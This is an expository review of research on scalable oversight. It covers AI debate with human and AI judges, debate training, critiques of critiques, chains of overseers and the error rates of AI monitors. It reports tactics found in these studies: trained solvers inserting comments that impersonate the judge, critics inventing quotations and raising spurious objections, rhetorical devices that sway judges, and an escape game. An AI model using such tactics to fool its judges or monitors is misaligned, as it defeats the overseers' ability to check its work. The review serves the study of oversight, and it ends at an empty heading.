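Even a judge with no opinion about the case may respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent character, chosen because readers had found them especially suspicious. Each debater described the scene, made its case and replied to the other. They could interpret the evidence as they liked but could not invent any.

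Each story had one plain debate. In the other 64 debates, the researchers had an AI model rewrite one side's argument and reply to include one of four devices, leaving the other side's words alone:

- Anchoring uses an early piece of information to shape how the judge sees everything that follows.
- Fallacies include attacking a position the opponent doesn't hold and treating one event as the cause of another because it came first.
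- Jargon makes an argument sound expert without adding any substance.
- Verbosity makes an argument longer.

The side using the device was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the researchers could separate the effect of the device from the effect of being right. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a small bonus for naming the culprit. On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. For example, a side that would have won 50 of 100 debates without a device would win about 59 with one.

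| Device | Shift towards the side using it | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four shifts was significant on its own, and there is no evidence that they differ in size. The experiment supports the claim that devices of this kind work, but it doesn't show which ones do. Verbosity is especially doubtful because the longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, and a judge who gave weight to it wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

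The average shift also comes from debates that the researchers had selected to be effective. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate beforehand, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away. Otherwise, they had it rewritten again. A debater that used the same devices without this screening would probably gain less, while one that could practise against a judge many times might gain more, since it would be selecting more thoroughly.

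After giving their verdicts, 30 percent of judges correctly identified the side with the device, and 11 percent correctly named the device. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Liu and colleagues suggest that people discount an argument when they recognise the device. But the judges answered this question after deciding, so having already rejected an argument might also have made them more willing to call it biased.

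Speaking order seemed to matter even more than the devices. Judges found the culprit 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. Llama, one of the small models in the other October study, showed a similar bias toward the argument presented first. But the order was fixed within each of the four detective stories, and the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may just have been easier to solve. Running every debate in both orders would have distinguished the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories.

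Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who focused on other things, such as motive. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that directs them to the evidence, the logic and each side's replies. This might help, but the more accurate participants may have looked for physical evidence because they were already better at the task. Nobody has yet tested whether telling other people to focus on physical evidence would improve their verdicts.

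### Whether the findings conflict

The two October studies made different comparisons, so their seemingly opposite conclusions about human judges don't necessarily conflict. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared verdicts on debates with and without a device. Everyone in the Liu experiment read a debate, so the result can't show whether those people would have done better or worse with no debate.

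Both findings can be true at once. Suppose plain debates bring judges to 58 percent accuracy, and a device moves verdicts by 9 points. If only the dishonest side used the device, accuracy would fall to about 49 percent, erasing most of the benefit of debate. If only the honest side used it, accuracy would rise to about 67 percent. These figures combine two quite different tasks, so they only illustrate that a shift of this size would matter.

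The effect is less clear when both sides use such devices. Carro and colleagues instructed both debaters to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic, and judges still improved, which suggests that rhetoric on both sides need not cancel the advantage of the truth. Liu and colleagues gave a device to only one side at a time. This is a good way to measure the device's effect, but two copies of one model trained to beat each other are unlikely to differ in this way. Devices that help a liar more than an honest debater would be a more serious problem for debate, and neither study settles whether any exist.

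The rules about facts may also explain part of the contrast. In the science debates, the dishonest side had to deny things that had happened, and its opponent could cite Concorde as a counterexample. In the detective debates, neither side was allowed to state a false fact, so the honest debater had no outright lie to expose. The judge had to weigh two readings of the same evidence, and presentation can influence that kind of decision more.

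Neither study trained its debaters on human verdicts, so both leave open how much a debater could learn about a judge's weaknesses. Neither included the comparison that Recchia and colleagues consider most realistic, in which an adviser argues for the answer it believes. In 2025, they knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model of the time in which any oversight method had beaten such an adviser. The consultant in Carro and colleagues' study again argued for whichever side it was given. An experiment that addressed both gaps would randomly assign people to the honest adviser, a plain debate, or a debate in which only the dishonest side had learned what persuades them.

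## Experiments with AI judges and with training through debate

Training debaters on people's verdicts would take far more verdicts than people can give. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, needed about 50,000 verdicts for each question in a 2026 experiment. At two minutes a verdict, a single question would have taken one person about 1,700 hours, while an open AI model did the work for about $3.

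Researchers usually let a weaker AI model judge stronger ones. If the model stands in for a person, the results apply to people only if the same arguments mislead both. That is doubtful, since debate helped people in Carro and colleagues' experiments but did not make most AI judges more accurate. But a developer might use an older model to judge a newer one during training, and then the experiment tests the actual arrangement, including the risk that two models with similar training miss the same errors.

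### When a critic helps a weak judge

The usual baseline for this work is *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but debate can also be compared with having the judge answer the question directly. According to Carro and colleagues, debate offered little benefit over direct answering when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

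*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, looks for what distinguishes the cases where debate helps. A strong model, the solver, answers a problem and defends its answer. A copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker judge then decides whether the answer is right. The consultancy condition has no critic, but the solver still defends an answer it chose itself. This is close to having an adviser argue for what it believes, a comparison that Recchia and colleagues found missing from experiments with people.

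The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The researchers scored judges on how well they identified both right and wrong answers. For each kind of answer, they calculated

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and R is the share of such answers that the judge finds. The average of the two results is called macro-F1. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves everything is right 70 percent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 41 percent.

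The last column of the table shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the answer for themselves.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked the answer (consultancy, then debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99 percent, 98 percent |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88 percent, 91 percent |
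| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100 percent, 100 percent |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82 percent, 31 percent |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67 percent, 53 percent |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In these three pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to produce more of them.

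Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. The drop from 82 to 31 percent shows a risk in building monitoring chains, because adding a second monitor made the first one do less.

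Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which of them matters more. The three successful pairings also contained the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds a mathematics task and instead describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Five pairings are too few to choose between these explanations, so it remains unclear whether to improve the critic or the judge.

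Where debate worked, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. The judge was in effect adopting the critic's opinion, including its mistakes, which were mostly failures to object to a wrong answer. The critic was a copy of the model that had written the answer, so correlated errors may explain some of these failures.

In the successful pairings, one critique was enough, and further rounds of argument changed only 1 to 6 percent of verdicts. On the programming tasks, debate still did better when a second consultant replaced the critic, so its advantage there didn't come merely from using more computation.

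### Resolving a disagreement instead of judging it

If judges gain mainly by borrowing a stronger model's opinion, it might be better to let the stronger models settle the question between themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions from three sets of expert-level exam questions where two AI advisers disagreed and at least one was right.

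In disagreement resolution, the advisers share the goal of finding the right answer, whereas in ordinary debate each has to defend its first answer to the end. At each turn, each adviser reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker judge reads it and decides.

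Judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2 percent with debate. Picking one of the two original answers at random would be right about half the time, so debate doesn't seem to have helped these judges.

Jiang and colleagues also analyse where the gain comes from. If the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the advisers agree, then

accuracy ≈ share of cases where they agree on the right answer + share where they still disagree × judge's accuracy on those

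Suppose the judge can only guess, so debate gives 50 right verdicts on 100 questions. If the advisers come to agree on 60 questions and are right on 42 of them, the judge will guess correctly on 20 of the other 40, for a total of 62. But if the advisers are right on only 24 of the 60, the total falls to 44. Jiang and colleagues prove that the method beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if the advisers are well enough calibrated.

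The more often the advisers agree, the less the judge's ability matters. Jiang and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is one if the advisers are honest and make different mistakes. But it also means the judge does almost no monitoring, because a judge that accepts whatever the advisers agree on can't catch an error they share or notice that one adviser gave in to a confident opponent. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. They consider both methods vulnerable to dishonest models, but a dishonest debater at least has an opponent with a reason to expose it.

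### How training changes the debaters

Nobody had trained the debaters in these experiments on the judge's verdicts. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, which adds a loop:

1. The solver answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The critic, usually a copy of the same model with different instructions, argues that the answer is wrong.
3. The judge reads both and gives a verdict.
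4. The verdict becomes a reward. If the judge votes eight times and favours the solver six times, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. An algorithm adjusts the model to make responses that earned high rewards more likely, and the loop starts again with a new question.

The judge usually stays fixed, so over many rounds the model learns whatever persuades that judge. It can do so by giving right answers or by reward hacking, which means exploiting faults in how the reward works to earn more without doing the task better. When the fault is in the judge, reward hacking is a form of judge exploitation.

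Early training experiments mostly measured whether the judge improved. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first significant gain, after another researcher's earlier attempt had failed. The debaters argued about stories that the judge couldn't read. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, such stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and debaters can show the judge certified quotations. Debaters in the 2024 experiment had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Such training can make debates easier to judge, but it doesn't reward a model for choosing the right side.

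Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained models with prover-verifier games. According to Elasky and colleagues, a prover in these games writes solutions that a small verifier model evaluates, and repeated training makes the solutions easier to follow. This helps anyone who has to check the work, but a clear argument can still be wrong, and the games are designed to make solutions clear rather than to make their conclusions true.

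In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Wells and colleagues (2026) let the solver choose its own answer to mathematics problems and trained it against a critic. The solver became more accurate, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections. The solver can still improve when the judge wrongly rejects many right answers, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones more often, because it learns from which of its answers receive higher rewards. A developer who measured only the solver's accuracy would not notice that the judge was getting worse.

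Wells and colleagues trained a model that could already solve most of the problems. They limited its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text), probably to leave it room to improve. This makes it harder to tell how the method would work on problems that are difficult for a model at full strength.

### Training against a fixed judge

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares debate training with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge rewards the solver without hearing from a critic. The researchers trained a solver of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67 percent of the problems. The solver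 started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The researchers had an answer key but did not use it in the RLAIF or debate training. They used it to measure accuracy and to train another model as an approximate upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 percent |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7 percent |
| Answer key | 77.3 percent |

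Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The researchers calculate a 99.9 percent chance that debate's peak is really higher than that of the judge alone, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The answer-key result, which sets the upper limit, is also uncertain because it comes from a single training run.

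After accuracy peaked, the solver trained with the judge alone kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell, whereas with debate, accuracy stayed near its highest level. This difference matters more than the peak itself, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop training with the judge alone.

To follow the judge's performance, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

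(a × b − c × d) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

Here a is the number of right answers the judge approves, b the wrong answers it rejects, c the wrong answers it approves, and d the right answers it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and a judge approves 70 of these and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives it a coefficient of 0.58. If the solver learns to be more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the judge might approve 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones. The solver's reward would rise from 80 to 96 percent, but the judge's coefficient would fall to 0.24.

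In the experiment, the judge's coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments posing as the judge or as its opponent. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of its answers 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Although nobody had modified the judge, the changes in the text it read made it a worse monitor.

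With a critic, the solver didn't develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The researchers don't know exactly why debate kept the judge reliable. Two other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions side by side led to faster reward hacking than showing it one, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

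### The critic exploits the judge too

The critic earned its reward only when the judge rejected the solver's answer. This gave it a reason to raise false alarms, as the bonus for reported mismatches did in Rahman's restaurant example. Early in training, the critic often conceded that an answer was right, but late in training it rarely did, even when its instructions were to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about a problem's wording, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers.

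In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance. The researchers think that, without such restrictions, debate training will probably lead to models exploiting the judge by default. But a word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. It shortens both good and bad critiques without removing the judge's bias toward long texts.

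The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver was allowed to reply, its accuracy returned nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge. The solver's replies used capital letters and accusations as well as mathematics, so the exchange improved the verdicts but did not become more honest.

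A better-informed critic might not have solved this. In a separate test, the researchers trained critics with the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. Elasky and colleagues' second condition, that the judge must be able and willing to check an objection, therefore seems to matter in training too.

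Rewards overrode bad instructions as well as good ones. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training eventually raised its accuracy to about the same peak as before, because it could win more easily with right answers. They call this a relatively mild test. A tendency to deceive learned in earlier training might be harder to remove than an instruction.

The judge also considered only whether the final answer was right. An AI system like the insurer's, whose two outdated figures happened to cancel out, would have earned the full reward. Debate training could in principle reward sound reasoning, but this experiment didn't test whether it does. Debate training was also slower than ordinary AI feedback, because only about half of each batch trained the solver and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

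### Testing a judge before training starts

Training runs are expensive, so it would help to know beforehand how reliable a judge will be. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. These checks can rule out an unsuitable judge and critic, but passing them doesn't show that the judge will stay reliable during training, because they use arguments that haven't yet been optimised to persuade it.

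Arcadia Alignment tried to imitate that pressure without training. Its method, best-of-N, draws several answers and keeps the one the judge likes most. From a pool of 50 answers, the chance that n draws select the answer ranked r, counting up from the judge's least favourite, is

(r / 50)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / 50)ⁿ

The judge's favourite answer has a 2 percent chance of being selected with one draw and an 18 percent chance with ten. Raising the number of draws, n, therefore increasingly favours persuasive answers, much as training would.

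The experiment used 28 questions on programming, formal mathematical proofs and grid puzzles. Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. It lowered accuracy on the programming questions, even as the judge approved of the answers more often. Adding a critic reduced this exploitation of the judge on the programming questions and the proofs. A rebuttal from the solver then raised accuracy on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

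Selecting the critic's most persuasive objections made no clear difference to the solver's accuracy, but this result does not seem to extend to training. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, debate with a fixed critic did no better than ordinary AI feedback, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The results probably differ because best-of-N treats each question separately, whereas a solver in training can learn what a fixed critic misses on one question and exploit it on later ones.

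Arcadia Alignment recognises this limitation, and the Google DeepMind results suggest that it is serious. When Google DeepMind's researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the solver's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematics did. The solver may be able to exploit the same weakness in the judge on every problem, but each new problem needs its own solution. Best-of-N is therefore likely to underestimate the tricks that spread most easily in training.

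A developer can partly make up for this by giving the judge planted tests throughout training. The comments posing as the judge eventually appeared in nearly every answer, so even a modest number of tests would have exposed them. But the tests would not detect a trick that works only where nobody knows the answer, such as making a weak research proposal sound careful.

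## Experiments on critiques, critiques of critiques and the reliability of AI monitors

In debate training, a critic gets a reward when the judge rejects an answer, even if the critic's objection is false. Researchers measure how often critics are right by comparing the critiques with faults that experts have already identified. They have run similar tests on critiques of critiques and on AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

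### Critiques as an aid to people

Saunders and colleagues (2022) had AI models write critiques of summaries, pointing out inaccuracies and missing information. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than they found unassisted. However, the summaries were fairly easy to check, and the figure doesn't show how many mistaken criticisms the readers accepted.

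In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to critique code from real requests to an AI assistant. When the code contained errors that an AI had made by itself, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of that data did not involve programming.

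The 63 percent preference is weaker evidence than a count of bugs, because a rater can prefer a critique that is wrong. The critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a person into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones. The contractors therefore seem to have helped mainly by critiquing the critiques and rejecting false ones. They could do this to some extent even though the critic was better than they were at finding bugs.

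### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

Most experiments on oversight score only whether the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. A judge who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason gets full marks, but may have been lucky. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026, conference version) also tested the judge's reasons. Experts marked the specific errors in long worked solutions from fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming. A model had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Another AI model then decided whether its description matched the expert's.

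These are some of the results for the best model on each task, with human experts for comparison. The verdict scores are F1 scores for recognising correct work.

| Material | Verdict, best model | Verdict, experts | Error identified, best model | Error identified, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 94 percent | 55 percent | 80 percent | 34 percent |
| Sentences about surgery | 94 percent | 94 percent | 82 percent | 85 percent |
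| Arguments about whether code is correct | 97 percent | 89 percent | 77 percent | 60 percent |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | Not scored | Not scored | 40 percent | 26 percent |

The medical comparison is hard on people because a single clinician provided the expert score, while the answer key drew on several clinicians.

The last two rows concern critiques of critiques. The model read a programming problem, a proposed solution and an argument about whether the solution worked, and had to assess the argument. The best model did this better than the human experts. It did much worse on the subset of arguments that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, finding the mistake in 40 percent of them. The experts found it in 26 percent.

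Human experts often described the faults in these arguments differently from one another, so some of the low scores may reflect disagreement about what the error was. Even so, the weakness Recchia and colleagues found matters for monitoring chains, because a second monitor that relies on noticing wrong conclusions will tend to pass a critique that reaches the right conclusion by luck, much as someone comparing only the final figures would have passed the insurer's AI system.

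### Whether checking gets easier one level up

It is often easier to check an answer than to produce one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, asked whether it is likewise easier to critique a critique than to critique the original answer. For example, reviewing a long mathematical proof is difficult, but a critique directs the reader to particular steps, so judging the critique might be easier than reviewing the proof. If each further level of critique were easier to judge than the one before, a person could supervise work far beyond their own ability by judging critiques at a high enough level.

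Their procedure works as follows:

1. Two people answer a multiple-choice question and show their reasoning.
2. Two critics each read both answers, write an assessment and give their own answer to the question.
3. A further critic reads the question, both answers and both critiques, and answers the question again.
4. The chain can continue in the same way, with each new critic reading everything below.

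The researchers scored the answer at each level, not the quality of the critique. A critic could therefore succeed by solving the problem from scratch, without judging whether the earlier critiques were sound.

In the first experiment, 32 graduates worked on five sets of 64 questions from Chinese examinations in English, mathematics, Chinese reading, figure puzzles and civil service reasoning. Average accuracy across the sets rose from 64.3 percent for a single answer to 75.7 percent for a critique and 80.3 percent for a critique of critiques. The time for each step fell from 16.8 minutes to 15.4 and then 13.8, and people became more confident.

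### Extra levels or extra attempts

The person at the top of the chain benefits from everyone else's work. One critique of critiques requires two answers and two critiques first, for about 78 minutes of work in total. Five people could answer the question independently in roughly the same time and take a vote. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with votes that took similar effort. Averaging their results over the five sets gives:

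| Arrangement | Effort, in answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 64.3 percent |
| One critique of two answers | 3 | 75.7 percent |
| Vote of five answers | 5 | 75.8 percent |
| Vote of three critiques of the same two answers | 5 | 78.8 percent |
| One critique of two critiques | 5 | 80.3 percent |

The first level of critique looks worthwhile, because a single critique matched a vote of five answers with about three fifths of the effort. The benefit of the second level is much less clear. The second level beat a vote of three ordinary critiques by only 1.6 points, or about one question in each set of 64, and the two tied on Chinese reading.

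The researchers tried a third level on two sets, and it beat the best vote of equal effort by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in mathematics, again a difference of only two or three questions. The results support the claim that judgments get quicker and more accurate further up the chain. But most of the improvement over a single answer seems to come from more attempts and one round of comparison, and the experiment is too small to show that further levels add much.

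### People judging a stronger AI system's critiques

In a second experiment, the same people judged the work of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on harder mathematics and English questions. Both models answered these questions better than the participants did. The AI produced all the lower levels of the chain, and a person gave only the final judgment.

| Questions and model | Person answers alone | Person critiques AI answers | Person critiques AI critiques | Person critiques AI critiques of critiques |
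|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 percent | 53.1 percent | 56.3 percent | 54.7 percent |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 percent | 68.8 percent | 70.3 percent | 65.6 percent |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 percent | 59.4 percent | 67.2 percent | 64.1 percent |
| English, larger model | 34.4 percent | 67.2 percent | 64.1 percent | 71.9 percent |

People were more accurate than the AI output they were reviewing in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 8.6 points, which is good evidence that they did more than copy it. But the largest gains came from just reading the AI's answers. Adding another level of AI critique had mixed effects, and accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four cases. The results don't include a comparison with votes of equal effort, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the chain of critiques.

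Wen and colleagues also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This removed the cases where an AI system makes the same mistake every time. In those cases, its two answers would usually agree, leaving the person no disagreement to investigate. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well the method would work against an AI system's most consistent errors.

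### AI models criticising themselves

When AI models did all the work, critiques and critiques of critiques seldom improved much on the original answers. One reason becomes clear when the results are split by what the critic had read:

| What the critic read | Gemma 2 9B gave the right answer | Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two right answers | 64.3 percent | 98.4 percent |
| One right and one wrong | 42.3 percent | 55.5 percent |
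| Two wrong answers | 13.6 percent | 1.1 percent |

Qwen2.5-14B almost always kept a right answer that appeared twice and almost never reached the right answer after two wrong ones. When the answers disagreed, it was about as accurate as choosing between them at random. Adding levels of critique didn't help. At the third level, it was right 52.3 percent of the time after reading one right and one wrong critique, and 1.3 percent of the time after reading two wrong ones.

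The critics were copies of the model that had written the answers, so they probably tended to accept the same mistakes. These were small models from 2024, and the stronger models in *FindTheFlaws* assessed arguments about code much better. But that test used arguments with known faults and didn't require a model to correct its own habitual errors.

### Chains of increasingly capable overseers

Recursive critique adds levels of checking to one piece of work, while in nested oversight each level is a different AI system. A trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how reliable this would be.

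They had AI models play games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat the oversight. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is O and its opponent's is S, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

With equal ratings, the chance is 50 percent. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time.

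The researchers then related these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once no further improvement is possible. The slope can differ between the two roles. In the debate game, for example, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters.

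From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues calculated the chance of overseeing a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two debaters argue | 51.7 percent |
| Mafia | Identify, with fellow players, a secret opponent in the group | 13.5 percent |
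| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0 percent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a simulated company | 9.4 percent |

Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who chooses at random is right half the time, while a random player in the other games almost never wins.

### Why longer chains lose reliability

Shorter steps are easier, because each overseer faces an opponent closer to its own ability. But every step has to succeed, since a system that defeats its overseer would go on to oversee the next one. The chance of success for the whole chain is therefore

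p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of success at one step. Suppose a total gap of 400 points, with each point of general ability adding one point of skill in either role. The result depends on whether the game favours the overseer when the two sides are equally capable:

| Steps | Neither side favoured | Overseer favoured by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 percent | 50.0 percent |
| 2 | 5.8 percent | 57.7 percent |
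| 3 | 3.2 percent | 55.7 percent |
| 4 | 1.7 percent | 52.0 percent |

Splitting the gap makes oversight worse if neither side has an advantage. If the overseer has a large advantage, two steps are better than one, but a third adds more risk than it removes. A chain can therefore extend good oversight somewhat, but it can't make up for a method that favours the system being overseen.

Reliability falls further with repeated use. If a whole chain fails 1 percent of the time and one failure is enough to lose control permanently, the chance of still being in control drops to one half after 69 uses.

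These figures are rough because Engels and colleagues calculated them from single-step games and never ran a chain. They also told the models to play hostile roles, and a truly hostile system may behave differently. Multiplying the success rates assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If failures tended to happen together, the whole chain would succeed more often than the product suggests, though no more often than its weakest step. By contrast, when several monitors check the same work, shared errors make the extra monitors less useful.

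### How often monitors miss faults and raise false alarms

A developer choosing a monitor needs to know how much misbehaviour it misses and how often it wrongly flags a well-behaved system. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 22 AI models. It used 1,505 examples, each pairing a good and a bad response to the same task. The bad responses included unsafe answers, insecure code, answers that followed a misleading hint, and attempts to score well without doing the task properly.

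The miss rate is the share of bad responses that the monitor accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good responses that it flags. Across the 22 models, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54). The researchers also compared asking for a verdict alone with asking the monitor to quote evidence for any accusation. These are the overall results for four monitors:

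| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 percent | 7 percent | 36 percent | 58 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 percent | 13 percent | 41 percent | 53 percent |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 percent | 25 percent | 32 percent | 50 percent |
| Qwen3-14B | 30 percent | 20 percent | 39 percent | 36 percent |

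Asking the four monitors for evidence made them all miss less, but three also raised many more false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that having to quote evidence encouraged monitors to read too much into passages that were easy to quote.

Half of the responses in the benchmark were bad, but misbehaviour is usually much rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are bad. At the rates in the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash without evidence would catch 85 of them and flag 3,564 of the 9,900 good ones, so about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. This estimate probably exaggerates the problem, since many good responses in the benchmark came from tasks designed to invite misbehaviour and would look more suspicious than ordinary ones. Some labels may also be wrong, because for some questions the researchers relied on people's earlier preferences between two responses, and the less preferred response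 isn't always harmful.

### Training a monitor on known faults

Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to detect misbehaviour. When they trained it on insecure code, its miss rate for insecure code fell from 59 percent to zero, with only 3 percent false alarms. But its miss rate for code that exploited a loophole in the task rose from 49 percent to 86 percent. When they trained it on all 153,581 examples, which added other kinds of misbehaviour but not this one, it still missed 70 percent. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

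A developer who tested the specialised monitor only on planted insecure code would conclude that it was nearly perfect, and wouldn't discover that it had become worse at detecting other faults.

### Judges that contradict themselves

A judge's own output can reveal some of its failures without an answer key. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four small models as judges of whether AI responses complied with rules on matters such as privacy and transparency. It looked for cases where a judge's explanation described a violation but its verdict said there was none, and for other contradictory or missing entries. Between 2.5 and 6.5 percent of the judges' entries were incoherent in one of these ways.

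Coherence was a poor guide to accuracy. Dussert also compared the judges with an answer key covering 49 cases, each with four yes/no questions. Mistral 7B's explanations clearly supported its scores 92.7 percent of the time on the first set of tasks, but it agreed with the answer key on only 51.5 percent of questions, about the same as guessing. The most accurate judge, Phi-4-mini, agreed on 69.1 percent.

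Consistency under repeated questioning was no better a guide to accuracy. Mistral scored 51.5 percent in all three question orders that Dussert tried, while Phi-4-mini lost about 11 points in one of them. An organisation that chose its judge by stability alone would have picked Mistral, which had almost no ability to detect violations. The study is small and used models that run on a laptop, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to leading systems. The warning about coherence probably still applies to them, because a judge of any size can give a clear explanation for a mistaken verdict.

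### Leniency towards similar models

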